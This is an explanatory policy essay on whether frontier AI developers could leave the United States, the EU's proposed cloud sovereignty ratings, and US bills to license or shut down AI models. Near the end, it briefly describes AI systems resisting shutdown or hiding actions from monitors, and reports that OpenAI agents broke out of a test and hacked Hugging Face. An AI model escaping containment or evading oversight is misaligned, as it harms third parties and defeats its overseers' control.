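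Leicht expected Europe to catch up too slowly to matter. In March, the most ambitious European project, a 1 GW site in France, was still only a memorandum of understanding. The EU's planned "AI gigafactories" would not open before 2028. The European Commission has spoken of building four or five, with about 100,000 chips each. Five would together have half as many chips as the one American campus, though the chips would be newer and faster. Britain announced more computing projects in June. In *UK Sovereign AI*, Hazell (2026), who works at the University of Bristol's supercomputing centre, thinks the projects' value will depend on how quickly the country turns them into a coherent strategy.

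Anthropic has tied itself more closely to American suppliers. By 30 September 2026, it had committed to spending about $895.4 billion, nearly all of it on computing, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. At its third-quarter revenue of $16.96 billion, it would need about 13 years to take in that much. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic's IPO* reports that the commitments include at least $110 billion to Amazon, about $114.5 billion to Google and $44.9 billion to Microsoft, and that Anthropic must pay for much of the total whether or not it uses the capacity. If it left and lost access to American data centres, it might have to keep paying for them.

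The other obstacle Leicht identifies is capital. He predicted that Anthropic would not give up the chance to be the first big AI company on the New York markets for a "lukewarm" London listing in late 2027. Anthropic did list in New York, raising $81.3 billion on Nasdaq in November, according to The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026).

Capital is a weaker obstacle than computing power because foreign companies can also list in New York, as the British chip designer Arm did in 2023. Ordinary shareholders could not easily veto a move either. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), the prospectus for its listing, the founders have 50.1 percent of the votes on general shareholder matters, and an independent trust can choose most of the directors. The founders and the trust could therefore probably agree to reincorporate abroad. But investors would want to know whether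 the US government would let the company keep operating after it left.

### How the president could block a move

*Frontier AI companies probably can't leave the US*, by the AI safety research organisation Redwood Research, argues that the president could stop a developer from leaving. To escape the US government's leverage completely, a company would have to move its chips, money, intellectual property and staff, and the president could block most of this without asking Congress.

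Taking chips out of the country is an export even if the company keeps them. American companies can send most chips to Britain or France without a licence, but the Commerce Department could suddenly require one developer to get a licence by sending it an is-informed letter, as abruptly as it acted against Anthropic in June. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic responded by sending senior technical staff to Washington that weekend to argue against the order. Smuggling is not a realistic alternative, since smugglers usually move a few thousand chips at a time and a frontier developer would need millions.

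A developer that left its chips behind and bought new ones abroad would face slower pressure. The US government could threaten to cut chipmakers off from American equipment and software if they supplied the developer. The government did something similar to the Chinese company Huawei, but about 16 months passed between the first restrictions in May 2019 and the cut-off of most advanced foreign-made chips. Huawei survived with a large home market and state support. A developer in Europe might also survive, but it would struggle to stay at the frontier.

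The president could block the money under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, the 1977 law that Trump used for his tariffs. Once he declares an emergency over an "unusual and extraordinary threat" from abroad, he can freeze assets or stop transactions in which a foreigner has an interest. This would cover a lease on a Canadian data centre or an investment by a French pension fund. Banks would have to comply at once. The Supreme Court's tariff ruling probably wouldn't help the developer, because Redwood distinguishes taxes from outright restrictions and the law expressly mentions blocking transactions.

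Redwood is less convincing about model weights. It claims that moving a company's intellectual property abroad would be illegal, but one reader replied that weights did not seem to be export-restricted. The reader was right in practice, since the only general control on weights was in the unenforced Diffusion Rule. Without that rule, a developer can probably copy its weights to a server in Dublin legally. But Commerce could forbid this almost immediately, and it would have a stronger legal basis than in June, since the weights themselves would leave the country.

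Staff are the hardest part of a developer for the government to keep in the country. Redwood accepts that individuals could leave with their own money, though it doubts that what they remember would be enough to compete. The State Department can revoke a citizen's passport on national security grounds, and the Supreme Court upheld this in 1981 against a former CIA officer who was exposing agents. Revoking the passports of hundreds of engineers who wanted to work in Toronto would be much harder to defend. Visa powers are poorly suited to keeping staff in the country, because expelling foreign engineers would help a developer that wanted them abroad. They are more useful as a punishment. Anthropic's prospectus lists visa decisions affecting its staff among the possible consequences of its political positions, according to Newsbeast's *Η Anthropic εισάγεται στο χρηματιστήριο και προειδοποιεί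 τους επενδυτές*.

| Power | What it could stop | Speed | The developer's chances in court |
|---|---|---|---|
| Export licence requirement for one company | Moving chips and probably weights | Hours | Poor, since most of the usual law for suing agencies doesn't apply |
| Emergency powers over transactions | Foreign leases, payments and investments | The same day | Poor for money, better for information |
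| Pressure on chipmakers | Buying new chips after the move | Months | Poor, since chipmakers have little reason to sue |
| Passports and visas | Travel by particular employees | Days or weeks | Fair for citizens, poor for foreigners |

A developer would have two reasonable arguments in court. It could claim that the government was punishing it for its opinions, as Anthropic did in California. But Judge Lin ruled for Anthropic partly because nobody in government had seemed worried about the company before the dispute. If a developer tried to leave, officials would have an obvious reason to stop it that had nothing to do with its opinions. The developer could also argue, as Legion did about Fable 5, that its model counts as protected "informational materials". In 2020, federal judges relied partly on that protection when they blocked Trump's restrictions on TikTok, though no court has extended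 it to model weights.

Winning in court might not be enough to let a developer leave. Even if a judge acted as fast as Lin did, a developer with frozen accounts could miss payroll while it waited. Cloud companies, landlords and banks might also refuse to help with the move until the last appeal was over.

Redwood points out that the president can block a departure more easily than he can nationalise a company. The president generally needs authority from Congress to seize private property, and the Supreme Court ruled against Truman's seizure of the steel mills because he lacked it. A developer could therefore lose its freedom to leave long before the government had any legal power to take it over.

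### What Redwood's readers objected

Several readers doubted that the government would use these powers. Trump has gone out of his way to let Nvidia sell chips to China, and American companies are building huge data centres in the Gulf, so these readers saw little reason for him to stop a company from moving to an ally. Redwood's author called this fair evidence but only a weak reason to change his mind. Chip sales bring profits and jobs to the United States, and the government can end them later, whereas it would be hard to make a company come back.

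The author's argument is stronger than the objection, but he underrates a factor the objection points to, which is the president's wide discretion. The outcome would depend on which company asked. A company on good terms with the president might get permission to put most of its business abroad. A company in a fight with the Pentagon would be much less likely to get permission, though it would have more reason to ask.

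Another reader suggested that a developer could move to Europe and keep renting American data centres. This would be cheap, but the US government would still have power over the company, because it could order the cloud companies to cut off its access. Leicht made the same point in March. Since then, Commerce has claimed the power to license remote access to chips for Chinese customers, and it could try to extend that power to a developer that had moved to Europe.

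A stronger objection is that a developer could move gradually, by building each new data centre abroad and leaving the old ones behind. Chips age quickly, so over two years or more, the location of the present chips matters less than where companies install the next ones. The developer wouldn't have to export any used chips, but US export rules would still cover many of the new ones. This route works only if the government doesn't notice or doesn't mind for several years.

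It is also unclear where a developer would go. Some readers thought that every country rich enough to host one was in the sphere of influence of the United States, China or the EU, and that Canada depended too heavily on American trade to resist pressure. One reader replied that a company that built near-human AI in Canada might make the country more independent. Another answered that a company that already had such a system before moving would never get out, because soldiers could seize its servers.

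### Weak courts and the chance to leave

Checks on the president affect both a developer's desire to leave and its ability to do so. While courts and Congress reliably stop unlawful orders, a developer could probably defeat an attempt to trap it, but it has little reason to go. If those checks fail, it has a strong reason to leave, but the president could freeze its accounts and nobody could force their release. Threatening to leave is therefore least effective against a government that is free of these checks, which is when a developer would most need the leverage.

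Leaving is most feasible early, while the courts still work and the government is not paying much attention. But an early move looks like an overreaction. The developer would give up the world's best supply of chips because of something that might never happen, and its rivals would stay and overtake it. Anthropic is especially unlikely to leave because, as Leicht notes, it believes the next few years will be decisive.

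A developer in a small country with weak courts could leave more easily than one in the United States, because the small country's government has no comparable power over foreign banks and chipmakers.

### Moving part of the business

Leicht makes the less dramatic proposal that American developers have a "sizeable minority" of their computing power, business and government work in allied democracies. He still thinks the American project is the best realistic option, and hopes a credible alternative would improve how the US government behaves.

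Leicht expects three benefits for the allies. They would gain bargaining power, because a group of countries that could switch off 10 percent of the computing power used to run AI could push up prices everywhere. He compares the allies to oil exporters that have had influence despite their small shares of world supply. They could also enforce contracts, since a developer that stopped serving French customers would risk losing the use of its French data centre. And they could tax some of the profits if AI replaces workers who now pay income tax, although he admits that they would have to offer low rates to attract developers.

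The host countries would have to offer a lot. Leicht suggests long government contracts, money from pension and sovereign wealth funds, faster approval for power plants and data centres, and copyright rules as permissive as American ones. He thinks Canada and Europe should start the group, with Britain in a leading role. If Anthropic placed a fifth of its current computing commitments with these countries, they would need to host about $179 billion worth. For comparison, Britain's new state-backed AI research lab has £40 million.

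The plan would give developers less protection from Washington than it seems to. If Claude had been running in Frankfurt in June, Commerce's order would still have forced Anthropic to cut off its German users. Germany could have shut the data centre in response, but this would have punished Anthropic for obeying its own government. The threat of a shutdown might deter a president who wanted to protect the company, but Trump had little wish to protect Anthropic.

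A service could continue through such an order only if someone outside the United States had both the weights and a legal right to run them. A developer could leave a model with an independent trustee in an allied country, with instructions to keep running it if the parent company had to stop. The US government would probably treat this as evasion, and few developers would risk it. Without such an arrangement, foreign data centres protect customers from fires and power cuts much better than from an order by the Commerce Department.

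A developer with staff, spare chips and customers abroad would still need less time to move if the situation became much worse. If it wants to build outside the United States, allied democracies are safer hosts than the Gulf monarchies. France, Britain and Canada all score higher than the United States on V-Dem's measure of checks on the executive, so if one of their governments seized a developer's data centre, the developer could expect a court to hear its case. Leicht wants to give these democracies the same power over a developer's data centres that makes Abu Dhabi a risky host. That power is tolerable mainly because their courts can limit how they use it.

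Leicht worries most about retaliation. He advises allies to present the plan as an investment in American companies without mentioning the rule of law or the Pentagon, to keep the US government informed, and to let it limit what technology may move. He also opposed public offers to Anthropic because he thought they would force the company to reject them loudly to prove its loyalty.

This is shrewd, but it fits poorly with democratic government, because a European minister would have to ask parliament for tax breaks and relaxed copyright rules without giving the main reason for them. American officials could also learn that reason from Leicht's essay.

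Redwood expects a backlash even against a gradual departure, which seems too pessimistic for now. The administration promotes American AI abroad and helped arrange the campus in Abu Dhabi. It has also dropped the Diffusion Rule's limits on how much American companies could build overseas. Officials seem to object more to the idea that a company is escaping than to foreign data centres.

Developers also have ordinary business reasons to build in other countries. Anthropic's prospectus warns that most of its data centres are in the United States, where local opposition, moratoriums and power failures could disrupt them. TNOnline's *Anthropic cita movimento contra centros de dados nos EUA como um problema* reports that the company is expanding its international network partly to depend less on the country. An American president would find it hard to call that disloyal. But a company worried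 about planning permission and electricity may choose the Gulf over Europe.

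## Europe's plan to rate cloud and AI suppliers by foreign control

Frontier developers will probably stay in the United States, so European governments that use their services will remain exposed to US government orders. On 3 June 2026, the European Commission proposed rating cloud services by how much control a foreign government has over them. Public bodies with sensitive work could then buy only services rated sufficiently free of that control. The plan is part of a wider push for sovereign AI, meaning AI that a country can run without another government's permission.

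Three foreign companies hold over 70 percent of the European cloud market, according to the European Commission's memorandum to its *Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026). EU suppliers' share fell from 29 percent in 2017 to 15 percent in 2022. Western officials have long discussed this kind of rule for Chinese suppliers such as Huawei, but the German Marshall Fund's *Europe Tackles Tech Sovereignty* points out that the main target this time is the United States.

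### The Criminal Court's email and the June order

In February 2025, President Trump imposed sanctions on Karim Khan, chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court in The Hague. The court had issued an arrest warrant for Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu. American companies that serve a sanctioned person risk prosecution, and in May the Associated Press reported that Khan had lost his Microsoft email account and moved to a Swiss provider.

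Microsoft denied ever stopping or suspending its services to the court. But it also referred to the "disconnection" of the sanctioned official, so its denial covers only the court and leaves open who cut Khan off. Even on Microsoft's account, a US sanctions decision affected the email of a prosecutor in the Netherlands. That autumn, the German press reported that the court would replace Microsoft's office software with an open-source German package.

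In the second case, the June order led Anthropic to switch off two Claude models nine days after the Commission published its bill. Mondaq's *EU's Data Sovereignty Response to US AI Bans* describes the suspension as a demonstration of the dependency that European policymakers had warned about. Reinier van Lanschot, a Dutch member of the European Parliament who is helping to steer the bill, later made the same complaint about Europe's critical systems, saying that "someone else can switch it off".

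France's AI and Digital Council, an advisory body, read the June order as a cut-off of foreign services. Théodore Christakis, a professor of international law in Grenoble, argues that it was a security measure and was not aimed at Europe. He seems right about the motive, since the order covered foreigners everywhere and there is no sign that the US government wanted anything from Europe in return.

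The council's reading better describes the order's effect, because European customers lost the models without any chance to object. But how customers should prepare also depends on the American government's motive. If it suspends one model over a flaw, it will probably restore the model within weeks, so a second American supplier may be protection enough. A second American supplier would not help a customer the government wants to punish, because the government can stop every American supplier from serving that customer at once. The Criminal Court case is therefore better evidence for the Commission's plan than the June order, although the case concerned one man's email.

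High ratings would not have kept the suspended models running in Europe. The June suspension would not have affected a ministry that used only the most independent services, because it would never have had those models.

### What a supplier must show at each level

The European Commission's *Annexes to the Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026) set out four "Union assurance levels". At every level, the supplier must have a legal base in the EU and generally keep its equipment and its customers' data there. The requirements on ownership, staff and software get stricter with each level.

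| Level | Foreign control of the supplier | Staff and support | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Allowed | Some support may come from outside the EU | The supplier |
| 2 | Allowed if the supplier can block interference | In the EU | Independent auditor |
| 3 | Only from countries the Commission has approved | EU citizens, working in the EU | Independent auditor |
| 4 | Not allowed, and no foreigner may control the software's development | EU citizens, working in the EU | Independent auditor |

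"Control" means the ability to exercise decisive influence over a company, directly or through other companies. At level 2, a foreign-owned supplier must show that its owner cannot read customers' data, interrupt or degrade the service, or make the supplier obey foreign sanctions that EU or national law does not recognise. At level 2 and above, nobody may use data generated by the service to train a foreign AI system.

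A supplier applies for a rating from the authority in the EU country where it has its main establishment. Other countries' authorities then have 60 days to object, and the Commission settles any disputes they can't resolve. The rating is valid across the EU. An auditor must review ratings at levels 2 to 4 every year.

The levels apply to cloud services, and there is no separate scale for AI models. But governments will often use a model through a cloud service, so the rating will affect which models they can use. A European cloud company that passes requests to a model in Virginia would fail even level 1 unless the public body had explicitly agreed to let the data leave the EU.

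### Which contracts the levels govern

Every public body that buys cloud services for its own use would need at least level 1. Governments would also have to list the activities that help preserve public order, in sectors such as energy, transport and health as well as defence, justice and policing. They would assign each activity a level from 2 to 4, and the Commission could overrule them if it thought the level was inappropriate.

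Public bodies can depart from the rules if no suitable rated service exists, if they received no suitable bids in a similar tender within the past year, or if the cost would be disproportionate. Private companies are mostly free to ignore the levels, though the Commission could impose similar duties on those in critical sectors. The Commission expects only about 1 percent of public services to need level 4, according to Mondaq's *European Commission's Proposed Cloud Sovereignty Framework Creates New Compliance Tiers* (2026).

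Matheson's *European Parliament Presents Draft Report On The Cloud And AI Development Act* (2026) reports that van Lanschot and his co-rapporteur, Diego Solier, presented their draft changes to the bill on 11 November. The draft is not yet Parliament's position, and Parliament must still agree a text with the member states. The target for adopting the law is late 2027.

Governments would then have a year to assess their risks and up to another year to switch suppliers, so some ministries would not have to do so until around the end of 2029, almost a year after Trump's term ends.

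### An American firm applies for a high level

Suppose an American cloud company, Cascade, owns all of Cascade Europe, an Irish company with data centres in Dublin and Frankfurt. A justice ministry wants Cascade Europe to store case files and run an AI model that summarises them. The company can reach level 1 by assessing itself, but the ministry's work requires a higher level.

For level 2, Cascade Europe would have to move its night-time support from Seattle to Europe, let auditors inspect the source code of its parent's security software, and prepare a plan for switching to other software. The hardest requirement is that it must be "legally, technically and operationally" unable to comply with a foreign demand to hand over data or disrupt the service.

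Engineers can limit some of a US parent company's control over its European subsidiary by keeping the encryption keys in Dublin, blocking remote access from the United States and testing every update before installing it. Encryption protects files less well when an AI model processes them, because the model normally works on unencrypted text. Limiting the parent's legal control is harder, because the parent owns all the shares and could replace directors who refused to obey an order under the CLOUD Act.

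Special voting rules or a trust might restrict the parent company's control, and an auditor might accept that. The Commission is sceptical of the "sovereign" versions that cloud companies already sell in Europe, and says in the bill's recitals that they do not solve the problem of foreign laws that apply outside their own countries.

For level 3, the staff would have to be EU citizens, and the Commission would have to approve the United States as a home country for suppliers. To be approved, a country must meet all six conditions in the bill. The right-hand column is an assessment of how the United States would fare.

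| Condition for the owner's home country | The United States |
|---|---|
| The EU has approved its protection of personal data | Partly, since the approval covers only companies that join a scheme |
| Its powers over suppliers fit EU rules on access to non-personal data | Doubtful, because of the CLOUD Act |
| It cannot make suppliers disrupt a service or obey sanctions the EU does not recognise | No |
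| It has no measures that stop suppliers from providing advanced technology | No, because of export controls |
| Its market is open to EU cloud companies | Largely |
| It gives EU-controlled suppliers equal access to public cloud contracts | Uncertain |

Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, has said that the CLOUD Act makes the stricter levels "difficult to reach" for American companies, Mondaq reports. The condition on sanctions may be an even bigger obstacle, including for companies from other countries. Britain, Canada and Japan can also order their companies to obey sanctions, so those companies would pass only if the Commission tolerated powers that their governments normally use in line with the EU.

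Cascade could still get its software into level 3 by giving up control of Cascade Europe. It might sell 80 percent of the company to European investors, keep 20 percent without a veto, and license its software to the company. Auditors would examine every owner with at least 5 percent of the capital or votes, a lower threshold than the 50 percent in Anthropic's ban on Chinese-owned customers. A 5 percent stake would not disqualify a supplier by itself, but auditors would ask about vetoes, board seats and financial dependence.

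The annexes explicitly allow such joint ventures, but auditors must also consider whether a long supply agreement gives an outsider as much power as owning shares would. If Cascade's licence passed that test, the venture could reach level 3. The approach resembles SecNumCloud, the French certification scheme that the Commission's plan builds on, according to Hogan Lovells' *The EU's Cloud and AI Development Act (CADA)*. S3NS, a company controlled by the French defence group Thales, already offers Google's cloud technology in France under a similar arrangement.

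The venture would not reach level 4 while Cascade controlled the software's development. This restriction is meant to guard against a loss of updates. If Washington stopped Cascade from sending them, the venture's service would keep running, but its security flaws would accumulate until it switched to other software.

### A government's reach and its character

The levels are based on whether a foreign government could access the data or stop the service, and they take little account of how likely it is to do so. CMS's *Balancing sovereignty and innovation* describes them as a classification of suppliers' exposure to foreign law. A Canadian and an Emirati owner would face the same requirements at level 2, and level 4 excludes both, although Canada scores 0.87 on V-Dem's measure of checks on government and the United Arab Emirates scores 0.26.

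A rating based on reach is easier to audit, because an auditor can read a law or a shareholder agreement but would struggle to judge whether a country's courts will still be independent in ten years. It also spares officials from having to tell an ally that its democracy has become too weak. Most importantly, it covers cases like Khan's, where the loss of his email didn't depend on any American court losing its independence.

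But treating every foreign government as equally dangerous is wasteful. A European agency that wants to depend less on the United States might reasonably choose a Canadian supplier as a second source, because a Canadian minister who cut the agency off would at least have to justify the decision to a free press and independent judges. It would have much more reason to fear a supplier whose owner is based in a country where the ruler faces no such checks.

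The bill does involve some indirect judgement of a country's institutions. The first condition for level 3 is that the Commission has approved the country's data protection, and the Commission must consider the rule of law, human rights and people's access to the courts before giving that approval. Britain, Japan, South Korea and Switzerland have it, while China and the Gulf monarchies do not.

Even at level 1, foreign-controlled suppliers must also show that their home country does not require them to report software flaws to the government before the flaws are known to have been exploited. China has such a rule, so this apparently neutral condition would exclude many Chinese suppliers. An American and an Emirati supplier could still get the same rating at the lower levels.

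The levels also treat all EU governments as safe. V-Dem classed Hungary as an electoral autocracy for several years under Viktor Orbán, yet a Hungarian-owned company in Budapest could have passed the ownership test at every level. Hungary's own authority would have assessed the company, subject to objections from other countries. EU courts limit what a member state can do, but a French ministry might still prefer a Canadian host to one in an EU country where democracy is weakening.

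Rating suppliers only by whether a foreign government has power over them makes sense for defence and intelligence systems, where a single cut-off could be disastrous and the buyer can manage without the suppliers this excludes. At level 3, it would be better to also weigh how likely the government is to misuse that power. Otherwise, the condition on sanctions could exclude every useful ally.

### What sovereign AI costs

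The plan's biggest drawback may be that it leaves institutions with worse AI. Almost all the most capable models come from American companies, which would have to give up much of their control to offer them at level 3. Ministries could instead use European models, or models whose published weights anyone can download. Raconteur's *EU Cloud and AI Development Act* warns that the rules could push institutions towards certified suppliers that cannot support serious AI workloads. Using a weak model to summarise meeting notes is only a nuisance, but a hospital that cannot use the best tools for finding security flaws may be easier to hack.

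The scheme can also rate open models oddly. A French company could run a Chinese model's published weights on its own servers, and Beijing could not switch it off. That service might be rated higher than one running Claude in the same building under Anthropic's control. The source-code audits may catch hidden network connections, but they are poorly suited to finding a bias or hidden loyalty trained into the weights.

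The Commission hopes to close the gap by providing more public computing power for European frontier projects, and wants to triple the EU's data-centre capacity within five to seven years. The bill also sets a 12-month limit on permit decisions in special zones, though Euronews (2026) expects the new compliance burdens to undo much of that benefit.

Higher prices are the next cost. European suppliers are smaller and would have to pay for audits and local staff. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how likely a cut-off is, as in buying insurance. Suppose a ministry pays €10 million a year for an American service, a European one would cost €13 million, and a sudden cut-off would do €100 million of damage. The extra €3 million is worth paying if the yearly chance of a cut-off is greater than:

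3 ÷ 100 = 3 percent

If the European service's weaker model also wasted €2 million of staff time each year, the threshold would rise to 5 percent. These numbers are invented, but they show why the supplier's home government should matter. A ministry might put the chance of disruption well below 3 percent for a Canadian company and well above it for one that answers to a Gulf ruler. Governments must consider this risk when they assign a level to an activity, but once they have chosen level 4, the difference between a Canadian and an Emirati supplier no longer counts.

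European data centres would also keep using American chips. The annexes exclude hardware from the criteria, so even a level 4 supplier could buy all its chips from Nvidia. This dependence is probably unavoidable, and it is less dangerous than depending on a remote service, because chips a supplier already owns keep working after an export ban. Over several years, though, the US government could make European AI fall behind by refusing to license exports of new chips.

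Level 4 may also restrict chips more than it appears to. The exclusion for hardware seems to allow Nvidia's chips, but they need Nvidia's software to run, and at level 4 no foreign company may control the development of the software components. Read literally, this rule would stop a level 4 service from using those chips. Unless legislators fix this, the most sensitive ministries could have a sovereign cloud that offers very little AI.

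Critics also see the plan as protectionist. European Parliament Research's *Cloud and AI development act* (2026) reports that some organisations, mostly from outside the EU, consider the bill discriminatory. In tenders for innovative cloud and AI products, officials would have to give some credit for European technology, with a suggested maximum of 15 points out of 120. Two of the six conditions for approving a foreign country concern its openness to EU companies, which does not affect whether that country could shut down a hospital's computers.

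Others think the plan is too weak to help European companies much. Warso and Irion (2026), in *The Cloud and AI Development Act Proposal*, argue that it is more likely to preserve the status quo than to build an open European alternative. They seem closer to the truth about most contracts, because the Commission expects that most public services will not need the highest levels, and American companies can reach level 1 by assessing themselves. Van Lanschot and Solier fear "label shopping" and "sovereignty washing", and want accredited auditors to apply common standards across the EU.

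The charge of protectionism is more convincing for levels 3 and 4, which would shut most American-controlled suppliers out of some valuable contracts. To justify this, the EU relies on an exception in world trade rules that lets governments restrict public contracts to protect public order. Its defence would be stronger if legislators dropped the two market-access conditions, because removing them would not make ministries' data less safe.

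## Putting US government approval of AI models under law

Congress could decide by law when the executive branch may delay or stop an AI model, what officials must prove first, and who can overrule them. Unlike moving AI abroad or buying it from suppliers the US government cannot reach, such a law would limit the government's own powers. Members of both parties proposed laws of this kind in 2026, after officials had already begun approving new models without one.

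### How approval grew without a statute

The first signs of a US government role in approving AI models came in the spring, after Anthropic gave selected partners access to Claude Mythos Preview. Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* reports that the White House, mainly for security reasons, opposed the company's plan to expand access from about 50 companies to 120. In May, Google, Microsoft and xAI said they would give CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, early access to their models.

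President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June. The White House had abruptly postponed a nearly identical draft in late May (Lennett, 2026, *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*). The draft let the government have a model up to 90 days before the developer's other partners. The signed order, in one of its few changes, cut this to 30 days, though some industry officials had wanted 14 (BGR, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order*).

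*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) sets out a scheme based on models' hacking ability. The director of the National Security Agency uses classified tests to decide whether a model is a "covered frontier model". The developer can then give the government early access, and they jointly choose "trusted partners" who get the model before the public does.

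Taking part is formally voluntary. Section 3(c) provides that nothing in that section authorises mandatory licensing of new models. But officials can still use other laws, and ten days later Commerce used export law against two of Anthropic's models. Under another clause, no one has a right to enforce the order in court, so a developer that felt forced to take part could not sue based on the disclaimer in Section 3(c).

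OpenAI had planned to open GPT-5.6 to everyone. But on 26 June, while Anthropic's Fable 5 was still offline, it agreed to a government request to release the model only to a small group of partners and tell officials who they were. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news". On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch.

Officials reportedly finished the voluntary framework in early August and decided not to publish it. The order caps the government's head start at 30 days but sets no limit on how long a model may then stay with trusted partners. The framework may set one, but outsiders cannot check.

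### Licensing in all but name

*The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, an article from the left-leaning think tank Center for American Progress, argues that these steps amount to a licence, since officials now choose the standard a model must meet, help decide who gets it early and tell the developer when it may go on sale. In the article's view, the action against Anthropic is an implicit threat behind every later request.

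The article describes hypothetical ways a president could abuse the approval process. Before an election, officials could secretly name the Republican National Committee as a trusted partner and leave out the Democratic National Committee. They could also hold back one company's model while approving a model from a competitor, perhaps one in which the president's family has invested.

The election example is a little strained, because trusted partners are supposed to help protect critical infrastructure and the developer would have to agree to the choice. But the excluded party might never find out, and the order would give it no right to sue if it did. The second example is easier to imagine, since it needs only a delay that nobody has to explain.

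The argument is weakest on OpenAI's motives. The Center for American Progress is "certain" that OpenAI took note of what had happened to Anthropic. That is likely, but OpenAI was already working with the government and may have had its own reasons to cooperate. Altman's message shows that he was unhappy about the delay, but not that he was afraid. Whatever the reason, a leading developer waited for the government's permission, which set a precedent for both sides.

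The administration says it has no licensing system. In the order, Trump promises to work with industry and refuses to stifle innovation with "overly burdensome regulation". His approach has some merit. OpenAI waited only 12 days, and publishing the exact tests could show attackers which abilities worry American intelligence. That risk is a reason to classify the tests, but it doesn't explain why the procedure is secret too. A foreign lab would learn very little from knowing how many days officials have to reply to a developer.

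Trump has shown little interest in replacing the informal system with a formal one. On 14 September he ridiculed AI executives' calls for regulation and described the idea that AI will destroy the world as a "hoax", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). House Speaker Mike Johnson had said the day before that Congress could not rush AI legislation.

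### Why some people want a strong power to stop models

Many critics of the June order still want the government to be able to stop a dangerous model. Even the Center for American Progress accepts that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate. Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, argues that procedure should be set before an emergency. He thinks the episode proves the need for a statute, because officials had to improvise with a trade law that gave them no milder option than cutting off access.

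*Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) argues more broadly that governments should avoid strict rules for now while building the staff, information and flexible legal powers they would need in a crisis. It argues that an unprepared government is likely to regulate too harshly and incompetently once the danger is obvious.

Winter and Bullock would also let an agency decide which models the law covers, because definitions in statutes go out of date. A 2024 California bill would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. Within months, the Chinese company DeepSeek apparently spent less than $6 million on the final training run for the base model behind its leading system. Winter and Bullock admit that agencies are less accountable than legislatures, and suggest limiting agencies' powers and keeping them under congressional and White House oversight. However,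 White House oversight would not help if the president is the one who might abuse the power.

Others object to the shutdown power itself. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, quoted in Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026), says a government-mandated kill switch is "far more likely to be used in the wrong ways" than to stop an emergency. He also expects companies to meet the legal minimum and then stop competing on safety, but that concern applies to most safety rules. The risk of misuse is more serious because the government has already taken two models offline on a weaker legal basis.

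### The bills before Congress

The two main House bills date from 23 July 2026, and both have sponsors from each party.

The US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would create a permanent oversight system. Large developers would have to publish their safety frameworks and pay for yearly audits. Licensed independent organisations would assess the biggest companies. In an emergency, the commerce secretary could suspend or restrict a developer's activities, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026).

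The US House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), from Lieu and the Texas Republican Nathaniel Moran, is narrower. It would require developers to be able to shut down their systems and would let the secretary of homeland security order a shutdown after a serious incident.

The Remote Access Security Act, the House bill to extend export controls to remote use, mainly targets Chinese companies that rent American chips. But if Commerce could also apply it to models, an order like the one in June would be much harder to challenge, because remote use would then clearly fall under the export rules.

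| Proposal | Status |
|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | In House committees since 23 July, and still there on 9 September |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Introduced on 23 July; under consideration in mid-September |
| Remote Access Security Act | Passed the House 369 to 22 in January; the Senate had not passed it by mid-May |
| AI Emergency Button Act | A senator blocked an attempt to fast-track it on 16 September |
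| Senate negotiators' draft | Still under negotiation in mid-September |

LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) is the source for the act's dates. Louisiana Republican John Kennedy's Emergency Button Act would leave each company in charge of its own kill switch. That removes the risk of government abuse but doesn't address a company that refuses to use the switch. Rand Paul of Kentucky objected to the bill because it might cover ordinary software, such as tools for prescribing drugs, according to News' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026).

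The Senate draft would let the government block unsafe models and would also override state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). State laws are one of the few checks on AI companies that the president does not control, so overriding them would give him more influence over the industry. Any bill that Congress has not passed when its term ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse and have to be reintroduced.

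### What would allow officials to act

Under the Kill Switch Act, officials could act only after a "covered incident". Examples include an AI system resisting a shutdown, hiding its actions from monitors, or unintentionally killing at least 10 people or doing $100 million of damage. Incidents during structured testing don't count. The act would probably not have authorised the June order, because Amazon's researchers had found a weakness by testing the model and nobody had reported an attack.

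The same exclusion may also cover the incident that the bill's supporters cite most often. In July, OpenAI's agents broke out of a test and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. Tom's Hardware's *Bipartisan bill would require kill switches on the most powerful AI models* notes that an identical event would not appear to trigger the emergency power. A lawyer could argue that breaking into another company's systems is no longer structured testing, but legislators should settle this before an emergency. The bill also leaves out models with published weights, which nobody could recall.

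The FRONTIER Act would let officials act before harm occurs if a model poses an "imminent catastrophic risk". The threatened harm must be death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. For a cyber weapon, the model must also provide help that is not publicly available. This condition would have been useful in June because it would have required Commerce to check Anthropic's claim that rival models could find the same flaws.

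But the word "imminent" barely limits the power. The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending" one, and a risk can be present for years without causing harm. An official could argue that every very capable model poses a present risk. Requiring evidence that the harm itself is likely within days or weeks would limit the power much more.

The two bills also differ in how officials may change their scope. Under the Kill Switch Act, the secretary of homeland security would update the definitions every year. This would help the law cover cheap but dangerous models, but it would also let the secretary extend the law to companies it doesn't already cover. Under the FRONTIER Act, officials could only raise the thresholds for computing power and company size, so they could exempt developers but not add any. That leaves less room for abuse but makes it harder for the law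 to keep up with technology.

### Disclosure, courts, deadlines and Congress

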